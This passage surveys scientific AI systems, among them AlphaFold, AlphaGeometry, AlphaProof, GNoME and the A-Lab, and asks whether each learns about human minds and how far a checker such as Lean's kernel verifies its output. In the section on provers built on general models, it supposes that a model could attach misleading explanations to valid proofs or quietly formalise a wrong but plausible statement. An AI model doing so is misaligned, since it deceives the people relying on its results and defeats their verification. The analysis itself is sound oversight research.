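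The data do contain a faint trace of human behaviour, because the structures in the Protein Data Bank depend on which proteins researchers chose to study and under what conditions they measured them. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold 2 produces the structure most likely to appear in this archive. For instance, it can position the side chains around a zinc ion correctly even though the zinc is not in its input. The trace of human behaviour is far from a representation of what anyone believes, and the network can use it only to place atoms.

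AlphaFold also contains a lot of information about human bodies, since human proteins are among those whose structures it predicts. A crude version of Garrabrant's mutual-information check would therefore flag it for containing information about proteins such as haemoglobin. An overseer needs to distinguish information about human biology from information about human beliefs.

### Looking inside protein models

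Researchers have also inspected the internals of protein models, though most of this work concerns relatives of AlphaFold. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) examines a small, six-layer version of ESM-2, a protein language model. Such a model learns from protein sequences much as a text model learns from sentences, by predicting hidden letters.

Individual units in a neural network are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. Simon and Zou therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. If *x* is the list of numbers that the network computes for one residue, the autoencoder approximates it as

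*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern from the dictionary and each *f* is how active that pattern is. Most of the *f* values are zero. Each layer of the model had 320 units, and the dictionary for each layer had about 10,000 features.

Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-annotated proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features clearly matched a known concept, such as a binding site or a type of domain, compared with 46 of the original units. The features covered up to 143 concepts. When they shuffled the model's weights and repeated the analysis, they found features for single amino acids but none for the more complex concepts, so the features for those concepts reflect something the model learned.

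A few experiments went further than matching features to labels. Some features respond to collagen-like sequences, in which glycine occurs at every third position. When Simon and Zou increased the activation of such a feature at one glycine, the model also gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later. Features that simply detect glycine did not have this effect. Another feature was active on a protein that had no matching label in Swiss-Prot, and a second database showed that the label should have been there.

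Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, applied the method to ESMFold, which is closer to AlphaFold. ESMFold replaces the alignment with the output of a large protein language model, but it also has a trunk of 48 blocks with a pair representation. Properties of single residues were mostly present in the language model already, while the trunk computed the geometry. Adding the trunk's features raised the score for predicting which residues touch by 0.32, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. *PairSAE* (2026) applies the same method to the pair representations of models that, like AlphaFold 3, predict the structures of several molecules together.

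These findings are consistent with systems that represent only proteins, but they cannot prove that the systems represent nothing else. Fewer than 20% of the features in *InterPLM* matched Swiss-Prot concepts. Simon and Zou had a general language model describe a sample of 1,200 features, including some without a match, and its descriptions predicted the features' activity fairly well. But the study did not establish what many features do. In ESMFold, the dictionaries for single residues reproduced between 86% and 90% of the variation in the trunk's activity, and the rest is unexplained.

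The searches were also designed to find biology. Liu and colleagues had a language model give each single-residue feature a short label and place it in one of seven categories, such as burial, contact or functional site. None of these categories would suit a feature unrelated to proteins. The researchers ran the models only on proteins, so a feature that responded to something else might never have become active.

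These gaps are not very troubling for AlphaFold, because it is hard to see how such a feature could have arisen or what would activate it. The training data and the loss already made a strong case, and the interpretability work adds a little to it. For a system with broader training data, the case would have to depend much more on interpretability work, which at present could not support it.

### What biologists did with the predictions

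Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that measured structures covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins before DeepMind applied AlphaFold 2 to them. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute later released more than 200 million predictions for free. Their effect on research is harder to measure because biologists could not be randomly assigned to work without them.

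The Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, made one of the largest attempts to find out. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) traced citations to three central AlphaFold papers, both direct and through other papers. They compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists, and also looked at researchers who had adopted other important new methods in the field. They matched researchers on characteristics such as discipline, location and publication history.

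They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between groups. If users of a tool go from 10 structures a year to 15, while similar researchers who don't use it go from 10 to 12, the tool's estimated effect is three structures a year, because two of the extra five would have come anyway. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

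Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline. The increase was larger than for the other new methods on almost every measure. The proteins also tended to be less like those already in the archive. The effect on the number of publications was much smaller, at 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories, and similar to that of the other methods. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely to be cited by a clinical article, but the researchers and laboratories using it showed no increase in clinical citations.

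Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot claim to have isolated a causal effect. Laboratories with more money or ambition may have adopted AlphaFold 2 sooner and also have produced more structures without it. The study also counts anyone who has built on AlphaFold 2 as a user from then on, which overstates how much people rely on it. The often-quoted totals of publications linked to AlphaFold 2 deserve even more caution. The summary report gives 550,000 and the full report 681,000, and most of these publications cite it only through another paper.

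In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) examined whether AlphaFold 2 changed what biologists study. They grouped the proteins in 245,396 Protein Data Bank entries by sequence similarity. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of novel structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After its release the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the old trend had continued.

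This could have had other causes, since the COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted biology around then. But the change was concentrated in proteins for which AlphaFold 2 gives confident predictions, and Sun and colleagues found no clear break among papers that do not cite it. Papers that cite it covered 38.3% more novel sequences than those that do not. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers working on unfamiliar proteins need predictions more and are therefore more likely to cite AlphaFold anyway.

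Sun and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing papers that use structures, rather than determine them, with papers that mention genes but use no structural information. The share of papers on genes without a measured structure followed parallel trends in the two groups until 2020. By 2025, it was about five percentage points higher in the group that uses structures than the comparison would predict. There could be another cause, but it would have to affect one group and not the other.

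The structures from papers citing AlphaFold 2 also fit their experimental data less well on average. This difference disappeared when Sun and colleagues compared structures with equally sharp data. The average fit seems to have been worse because biologists were using the predictions on harder proteins, not because the predictions made their work worse.

AlphaFold 2 was trained on familiar proteins, yet it sends researchers towards unfamiliar ones. Sun and colleagues explain this with the ratio between a project's chance of success with the tool and without it. Suppose a prediction raises the chance from 60% to 75% for a well-studied protein and from 5% to 15% for an obscure one. The obscure project is still much riskier, but its chance has tripled while the other's has grown by a quarter, so some researchers will now find it worth trying. Whether a tool broadens or narrows a field therefore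 depends on where it helps most, and AlphaFold 2 can help with unfamiliar proteins even if it is less accurate on them.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar cases

AlphaFold 2 can handle proteins with no known structural relatives. After CASP14, it correctly predicted the overall arrangement of one with 2,180 residues. But it needs an alignment of enough related sequences. Its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 brings only small gains. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but relies on it much less to refine that shape.

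They tested this by removing databases from the search. Removing one large collection of sequences lowered the average score on the CASP14 proteins by 0.4 points out of 100, removing another lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins barely changed, but a few lost more than 20 points, so a good average can hide complete failures on proteins with few relatives. AlphaFold 3 gives the alignment a smaller role but depends on it about as much.

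It is harder to judge how well AlphaFold 3 does on unfamiliar drug molecules. Abramson and colleagues tested it on PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with small molecules bound to them. It did much better than conventional docking programs, even though those programs used information from the measured structure that would not be available in practice. The developers tested a version trained only on structures from before the test set, so it could not have memorised the exact answers, but they did not remove test cases that resembled the training data. A newly published structure may contain a familiar kind of molecule in a familiar pocket, and a high score on such cases does not show how well the network would do on unfamiliar ones.

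For molecules chemically bonded to the protein, Abramson and colleagues tried removing proteins similar to those in the training data, but that left only five groups of structures, which is too few to test anything. These systems are generally hard to judge because researchers have already used most of the good measurements to train them.

The evidence is mixed on whether the networks have learned the physics of binding or only what bound molecules usually look like. AlphaFold 2 forms hydrogen bonds correctly without any explicit rule for them, which is some evidence of general chemical knowledge. However, Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mostly store patterns of residues that evolve together and do not learn the underlying physics. AlphaFold 3 also sometimes gets simple chemistry wrong. In 4.4% of the PoseBusters cases, it produced the wrong mirror-image form of part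 of a molecule, although its input included the correct one.

Cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, is a good test because it is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 correctly predicts the closed shape when the drug is present, but also predicts it when the drug is absent. A system that had learned how the drug causes the protein to close should have predicted the open shape without the drug. Running AlphaFold 3 again from different random starts does not solve the problem. All ten drug-free predictions that Abramson and colleagues show are closed, and they acknowledge that repeated runs do not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution.

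## Can a theorem prover find proofs without learning about people?

AlphaFold learned from measurements of nature, but mathematics has nothing like them. Most of the available training data for a theorem prover is text that mathematicians wrote for other mathematicians. Published proofs skip steps that readers can fill in and spend longer on those that a referee might doubt. Training a network to imitate such proofs could therefore encourage it to learn about readers as well. Training would encourage this much less if the network's proofs were judged by a proof assistant, a program that can check proofs.

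### What a proof assistant checks

To prove a theorem in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a user writes the statement in Lean's formal language and then a list of steps called tactics. Each tactic is a small program that works on the current goals. Suppose the theorem is that if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true. The first tactic assumes P and Q and names each assumption. The second splits the goal into Q and P, and two more tactics prove these from the matching assumptions.

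Meanwhile, the tactics build an object called a proof term. In this example from *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the term is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean treats a statement as a type, much as a programming language treats "integer" as a type, and a proof as an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean only has to check that the term has the right type.

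A small program called the kernel checks proofs in Lean. *What is the kernel?* explains that Lean's designers kept it separate and minimal so that users would not have to trust the rest of the system. Tactics can be long, clever and full of bugs, but each has to produce a term that the kernel accepts. According to the Lean manual, their bugs therefore do not threaten the soundness of the whole system. A neural network that writes tactics does not threaten it either, because the kernel rejects wrong guesses, which only waste time.

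When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the proof uses. But Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a theorem can look finished when a result it depends on is unproved. Users can also declare convenient axioms of their own. The Lean manual therefore recommends listing the axioms behind a theorem and checking that only the three standard ones appear. The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that let a malicious program prove any statement, true or false. A second checker helps catch such errors. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can recheck Lean's entire main library.

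The manual's strictest procedure is for proofs that might be designed to mislead the user, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user writes the statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel and checks that it proves exactly that statement.

A proof that passes all these checks may still prove the wrong thing, because no program can tell what the person who wrote a formal statement meant. Suppose a problem concerns a positive number *x* with *x*² = 2, and the person translating it into Lean mistakenly declares *x* to be an integer. No integer has a square of 2, so the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from them, including *x* = 7. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of this. Hubert and colleagues found errors of this kind in miniF2F, a standard collection of competition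 problems. Some statements were false as written, and others had contradictory assumptions.

As an auditor of proofs, though, the kernel comes close to what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, because nothing a prover could learn about mathematicians would make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for plane geometry, is the clearest case of a prover that learned nothing about people. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts. The first is a symbolic engine that applies geometric rules to the known facts until it reaches the conclusion or finds nothing new. The engine also does algebra with angles, ratios and distances. For example, it can work out that *b* = *d* from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*. The second is a small language model that proposes new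 points when the engine gets stuck.

Their simplest example is a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are equally long. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine can only derive facts about points that are already in the diagram, and it fails to find a proof using A, B and C alone. The language model then proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine tries again:

1. BD = DC, because D is the midpoint of BC.
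2. The triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. The angles ABD and ACD are therefore equal.
3. D lies on the line BC, so these are also the angles of the original triangle at B and C.

Harder problems take more rounds. One from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, required three extra points. The language model cannot make a proof wrong, because it only suggests points and the engine does all the deduction.

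To train the language model, the developers started with random diagrams instead of problems. A program drew nearly a billion diagrams, and the engine derived whatever it could about each one. The program then traced which premises and steps each derived fact required. Suppose a diagram contains the triangle above and the midpoint D, and the engine derives that the angles at B and C are equal. This fact concerns only A, B and C, but its derivation uses D. The program therefore moves the construction of D from the premises into the proof. To write such proofs, a network has to learn when to introduce a point that the problem does not mention.

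After removing duplicates, the developers had about 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included such a construction. They trained the network from scratch on these theorems and proofs alone. It has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, the units of text that a language model takes in and produces.

People still wrote the engine's rules and chose the basic constructions for the random diagrams, including the centroid and other points that mathematicians have long found interesting. But none of this contains information about what anyone believes. Nobody designed the training problems, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer hardly applies. Trinh and colleagues note that most of the random theorems lack the symmetry that people tend to like.

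They tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems set since 2000, none of which appeared in the training data:

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, a general model from 2023, writing full proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Symbolic engine with human-designed rules for adding points | 18 |
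| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The average IMO gold medallist would have done slightly better than AlphaGeometry. GPT-4 had learned from far more text than AlphaGeometry's small network, but it added only one problem to the engine's score, while the network added eleven. The comparison favoured AlphaGeometry, because GPT-4 had only instructions and a few examples to go on. General models have also improved enormously since then. Still, the result shows that a network can find the key step in an olympiad proof without learning anything from human writing.

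AlphaGeometry's advantage over human-designed rules was smaller on a broader set of 231 problems, many of them easier. It solved 98.7% of the set, while the engine with those rules solved 92.2%. AlphaGeometry's formal language can express only about 75% of the IMO's geometry problems, and people had to translate each one into that language.

In at least one case, the translation lost part of the problem. A problem from 2004 requires a proof that a certain point lies on one side of a triangle, between two corners. The translated version required only a proof that the point lies on the line through those corners. AlphaGeometry proved this and also found that one of the assumptions was unnecessary, which gave a more general theorem. Neither proof shows that the point lies between the corners, as the original problem required.

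The successor, AlphaGeometry 2, is harder to classify. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) rates its performance on IMO geometry at gold-medallist level. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that its developers trained some of its language models from scratch and fine-tuned others that had already been trained on mathematical datasets. They also found that training in natural language worked about as well as training in the formal geometry language. The models trained from scratch on synthetic problems had no more chance to learn about people than the original AlphaGeometry did, but those that started from a pretrained model may have learned something about the people who wrote its training data.

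### AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry's training method requires a program that can generate random problems and an engine that can solve many of them unaided. Trinh and colleagues expect both to be hard to build in other fields, such as combinatorics, where researchers have only begun to define the objects formally. DeepMind's AlphaProof works on algebra, number theory and combinatorics in Lean, and its developers relied on human text to train it.

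AlphaProof's central network has 3 billion parameters. It reads the current goals in Lean, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. It first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical writing, which it went through roughly 50 times. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. These steps contain only about 5 million tokens of tactics.

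The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts problems and learns from its successes. People had written far too few problems in Lean for this, so the developers fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million formal statements in total.

In a test on 50 IMO problems, experts judged 60% of the translations correct, but only a third of those in combinatorics. The errors mattered little for training, because AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem. It chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, and it could learn from either result. But a proof of a mistranslated theorem does not establish whether the original is true.

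AlphaProof looks for proofs by searching a tree whose branches are tactics. At each point it tries the tactic with the highest value of

*γ*^(*T* − 1) + *c* · *p* · √*N* / (*n* + 1)

*T* is the estimated number of steps left, *γ* is a fixed number below 1, and *p* is the network's probability for this tactic. The search has tried this tactic *n* times and all the tactics at this point *N* times in total, and *c* determines how much it explores. The first term is larger for tactics that seem to lead to a short proof, and the second is larger for tactics that the network gives a high probability but the search has tried relatively little.

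Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and *c* is 1. The search has tried tactic A eight times and has not yet tried tactic B. A has a probability of 0.6 and an estimated five steps left, while B has a probability of 0.3 and an estimated eight steps left. A scores 0.84 and B scores 1.33, so the search tries B next. If B's estimate has not improved after four attempts, A leads again, by 0.89 to 0.69.

Each tactic lowers the score by one point, and an attempt succeeds only if Lean verifies the result. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts. The network learns from its successful proofs and disproofs, and it continues to train on Mathlib, which supplies a tenth of its examples. A standard copy of Lean checks every finished proof again, partly to make sure that it uses only the three standard axioms. This training rewards short, valid proofs, whether or not a person could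 follow them or would find them convincing.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof practises on these along with the original. Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of them with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. With practice on variants, it solved 58.3%, but this took an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

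At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Four of them asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a certain property. Gemini therefore proposed 500 possible answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. It eliminated at least 98% of these for two of the three problems it went on to solve, but only 7% for the other.

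After two to three days of practice on each problem, AlphaProof proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver medal score one point short of gold, but they took far longer than contestants are allowed.

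### How much human text did AlphaProof absorb?

Human writing entered AlphaProof in several ways, and in most of them only formal mathematics reached its network:

| Source | Amount | What reached AlphaProof's network |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | The text itself |
| Mathlib | About 300,000 proof steps | Formal steps written by people |
| Training problems | About 1 million in ordinary language and 3,500 that people had formalised | Formal statements, nearly all of them translated by Gemini |
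| Practice variants | 791 pairs of problems and variants, as examples for Gemini | Formal statements, many of them written by Gemini |
| Candidate answers at the 2024 IMO | 500 per problem, proposed by Gemini | Formal statements to prove or disprove |

Pretraining matters most to whether AlphaProof learned about minds. Hubert and colleagues describe the data in one place as publicly available code and mathematical texts, and in another as a broad web corpus that might have included discussions of old competition problems. In either case, people probably wrote much of it for other people. Programmers leave comments to warn colleagues about likely mistakes, and someone answering a question on a mathematics forum often has to work out what the asker has misunderstood. A network can predict such text better if it represents what somebody believes. It is an open question how much of this a network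 of AlphaProof's size learned, and how much survived the reinforcement learning. Hubert and colleagues do not report inspecting the network's internals.

Gemini had learned much more about people, but this is less of a concern because it gave AlphaProof only Lean statements. At most, the choice of these statements slightly reflects human interests.

AlphaProof might not have needed all this text. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining an essential foundation, but they do not report results for a version without it. AlphaProof's method comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Every game of chess starts from the same position, but a prover needs a large supply of different problems. AlphaProof may therefore have needed people's problems more than their proofs.

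### Provers built on general models

Many newer provers start from general language models. Hubert and colleagues mention Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both from 2025, which alternate between explanations in ordinary language and pieces of formal proof. ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle also build on general models. Such models have learned from broad human text, so their training gives no reason to think they lack a model of minds.

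At first, this broad background did not make them better at formal proof. On a set of 189 problems from the Putnam, a competition for American undergraduates, Kimina-Prover solved 1.6% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3%. AlphaProof solved 27.9% with two minutes of search per problem on one chip. The gap may have come more from AlphaProof's very expensive training than from the kind of text each system learned from. Results from 2025 are also a poor guide to what general models can do in mathematics now.

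The kernel checks these systems' formal proofs as strictly as AlphaProof's, but it does not check their explanations. A prover could give a valid proof with a misleading account of why it works or what it means, so the kernel's acceptance of a proof is not a reason to trust the accompanying explanation.

The formal statement is a bigger problem if the same model writes both the statement and the proof. A model asked to formalise a conjecture and then prove it might add an assumption that makes the conjecture easy, or define a familiar word in an unusual way, and the kernel would still accept the proof. This could happen by accident, as the errors in Gemini's translations show. But a model that knows what mathematicians tend to overlook would also be better at producing a wrong statement that looks right. The kernel's immunity to persuasion would not help then, because a person has to judge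 the statement by reading it. The comparator procedure avoids this problem if a person writes the statement and the model supplies only the proof.

The provers can be ordered by how much human text their networks learned from:

| Prover | Human text in its network's training | Is it free of a model of minds? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | None | Yes, as far as training data can show |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | None for models trained from scratch, mathematical datasets for others | Yes for the first kind, uncertain for the second |
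| AlphaProof | Code, mathematical text and Mathlib | Uncertain, though it had little reason to develop a detailed one |
| Kimina-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Seed-Prover and Aristotle | The broad text behind general language models | No reason to think so, since only the checker confines them |

Only AlphaGeometry and the versions of its successor trained from scratch meet the same standard as AlphaFold. AlphaProof is somewhere in between, and better tools for inspecting networks might show whether it qualifies. The difference hardly matters to a mathematician who has written the statement and wants only a proof, because the kernel checks proofs from every Lean prover in the same way. It matters much more when someone uses the underlying model for work that no kernel checks, such as refereeing a paper or deciding which conjecture is worth a year of effort.

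## What have materials-discovery systems found, and what has held up?

No program can verify that a proposed crystal is a useful new material the way Lean's kernel can verify a proof. Systems that search for crystals rely on a weaker check, a quantum-mechanical calculation of whether the crystal would be stable. A crystal that passes may still be impossible to make, or may be only a slight variation on a material chemists have known for decades.

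### Energy above the hull

A crystal is stable if rearranging its atoms into other compounds wouldn't lower their energy. Chemists estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave in a solid. Each compound's energy is given in electronvolts (eV) per atom, relative to the pure elements.

Suppose the elements A and B form a known compound AB with an energy of −1.0 eV per atom, and someone proposes a compound A₃B with an energy of −0.4 eV per atom. A₃B would not break up into pure A and pure B, because their energy is higher, at 0. But it could break up into AB and leftover A. Four atoms of A₃B have a total energy of −1.6 eV, while the same atoms arranged as AB and two atoms of A have −2.0 eV. Breaking up would release 0.4 eV, or 0.1 eV per atom, so A₃B should be unstable.

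The convex hull is a line on a graph of energy against the share of B. It shows the lowest energy that any mixture of known compounds can reach at each share, and stable compounds lie on it. Here the line runs straight from pure A at 0 to AB at −1.0, so at one quarter B it is at −0.5. The energy above hull of A₃B is its height above the line, which is 0.1 eV per atom.

Discovering a new compound can lower the hull, so a compound that counted as stable may no longer do so. If A₃B had an energy of −0.6, for example, it would be stable and would pull the line down on both sides. A compound A₇B with an energy of −0.26 would have been on the hull before, but the new line would pass through −0.3 at that composition, leaving A₇B 0.04 eV above it.

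Even with more competing materials included, the calculation would still usually describe a crystal at absolute zero, and it would not show how to make one. Diamond lasts at ordinary pressure although graphite is slightly more stable, and some compounds on the hull may never form because their ingredients turn into something else first and stay that way.

### GNoME

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a crystal's energy with much less computation than density functional theory (DFT). GNoME represents the crystal as a graph whose nodes are atoms, with links between atoms less than 4 ångströms apart. Its neural network starts with only the elements and the distances. It repeatedly updates the numbers that represent each atom using those of its neighbours, then combines them to predict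 the energy of the whole crystal.

A program generates most of the candidates by swapping some elements in known crystals for similar ones. It can also replace only some of an element's atoms. A second method starts from a chemical formula alone and, if the network rates the formula as promising, generates 100 random arrangements of its atoms. DFT then checks the candidates that the network selects, and the network is trained on the results. Over six rounds, the share of selected crystals that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. For candidates that started from a formula alone, the share rose from under 3% to 33%.

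| Number of crystals | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 1 billion | Candidates made by modifying known crystals |
| 2.2 million | Crystals that are stable compared with those in earlier databases |
| 381,000 | New crystals on the hull after all of them compete with each other |
| 736 | Predicted crystals that experimenters made independently |

Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced these results under the title *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. The 736 matches are good evidence that GNoME can find real compounds, because the experimenters were not following its predictions. But they are only about 0.2% of the stable crystals and do not show how many of the rest anyone could make. Merchant and colleagues also rechecked some of the results with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the new compounds of two or three elements remained stable. This supports using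 the approximation, but the more accurate calculation also assumes absolute zero.

Two experimental chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, examined the predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They read 250 entries in a smaller public collection and picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870. They found that each of the ten had essentially the same structure as a known compound, which was usually more symmetrical.

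The main reason is disorder, the random mixing of elements across positions in a crystal. One of GNoME's predictions, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium in separate, regularly repeating positions. These two elements are so similar that in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random. The crystal would then have the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂.

The zero-temperature assumption leaves out the effect of random mixing, which can be roughly estimated. Mixing lowers the free energy, which determines stability at a temperature *T*, by *kT* ln 2 for each position that two elements share equally, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is 0.076 eV. Two of every five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are in such positions, so mixing favours the disordered crystal by about 0.03 eV per atom, nearly three times GNoME's average error of 0.011 eV per atom. A more accurate network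 would not correct this, because the DFT energies it is trained on leave out the effect of mixing.

GNoME's partial swaps, which replace only some of an element's atoms, probably make this problem more common. About 61% of GNoME's stable crystals trace back to such a swap. Replacing half of an element's atoms can lead to a real ordered compound, as it does in the minerals called double perovskites. But if the new element is nearly identical to the old one, the real material probably doesn't have the order shown in the calculation.

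A sample of ten entries gives only a rough idea of how many structures on the list are really new. If a quarter of the entries had new structures, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 6% of the time. If 5% did, or about 19,000 crystals, it would miss them all about 60% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri had not found any strikingly new compounds, but they expect the list to include some. They consider the predicted compositions credible and the basic approach sound.

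Cheetham and Seshadri are harsher about the compounds' usefulness. About 41,700 entries, or 11% of the list, contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. The GNoME paper also lists 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which could replace the liquid electrolyte in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that these contain ions such as telluride and iodide, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down in a working battery. They would not call any of the 384,870 compounds a material until someone shows that it does something useful. The GNoME paper partly anticipates these criticisms by listing the effects of disorder and the difficulty of synthesis among the open problems.

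### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tries to make compounds that have so far only been predicted. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. For each target, a program searches 33,343 published procedures for similar materials and proposes up to five recipes. A second program sets the temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and measure it by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and a neural network uses this pattern to identify the compounds in the sample.

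If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program plans a new recipe. It avoids routes whose intermediate products are so stable that little energy is left to drive the last step. For example, the first route to CaFe₂P₂O₉ left 0.008 eV per atom for that step. A different route left 0.077 eV per atom and increased the yield by about 70%.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined these compounds and two more that had needed human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

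Disorder was again the main problem. An ordered crystal often produces extra X-ray peaks that its disordered version lacks. Leeman and colleagues found that two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known disordered versions of the ordered compounds the A-Lab was looking for. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds fit the X-ray pattern better than the target did. They argue that a laboratory claiming a new material must test whether known materials could explain its measurements, as well as whether the target fits them.

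In an *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed a target that had mistakenly been in the training data and reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis, and the retitled paper now reports 36 successes from 57 targets.

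The correction settles the dispute over novelty in the critics' favour, but what the A-Lab made is still partly in dispute. Szymanski and colleagues say that the pattern for each of the 36 targets fits satisfactorily only if the sample contains the target. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Szymanski's group counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known compound that the laboratory failed to recognise.

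Even with no new compounds, the A-Lab is a useful test of predictions and recipes. Only 30% of its 353 recipes produced their targets, and 30 of the 36 targets it made came from recipes based on the literature. Of the 17 targets it clearly failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, and three probably had errors in their computed energies. Across all the targets, computed stability did not clearly predict which ones the laboratory could make. But every target was on the hull or within 0.01 eV of it, so the hull may still be useful for ruling out compounds much further above it.

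### MatterGen

GNoME produces a long list of materials that someone then has to search for useful properties, whereas Microsoft's MatterGen generates materials to fit a chosen property. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes MatterGen as a diffusion model, like the last part of AlphaFold 3. It starts from a random crystal and gradually changes the elements, the positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating cell. The developers trained it on 607,683 computed structures, then fine-tuned versions of it on crystals with known properties. They needed only 5,000 labelled examples to fine-tune it for bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression from all sides.

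Zeni and colleagues call a crystal stable if it is no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The unstable A₃B in the earlier example would just about qualify. In a test of 1,024 generated crystals, 75% met this standard, but only 3% were below the hull of the largest reference database. The loose limit is reasonable for a first selection, since some compounds above the hull exist, but "stable" has a weaker meaning here than it does for GNoME.

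With 180 DFT calculations to spend, the fine-tuned model found 106 new structures with an extreme predicted bulk modulus, above 400 gigapascals (GPa), while screening existing candidates found 40. To test a prediction in the laboratory, the developers generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values. Filters reduced these to 75, experts chose four, and the laboratory managed to make one, a tantalum chromium oxide with the intended formula TaCr₂O₆.

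The target for this compound was 200 GPa, and DFT predicted 222 GPa. Four measurements averaged 158 GPa, with an uncertainty of 11 GPa. Zeni and colleagues use the highest of the four, 169 GPa, as their best estimate because the powder sample was probably not fully compact. Their claim to be within 20% of the target depends on this choice, since the average is 21% below it.

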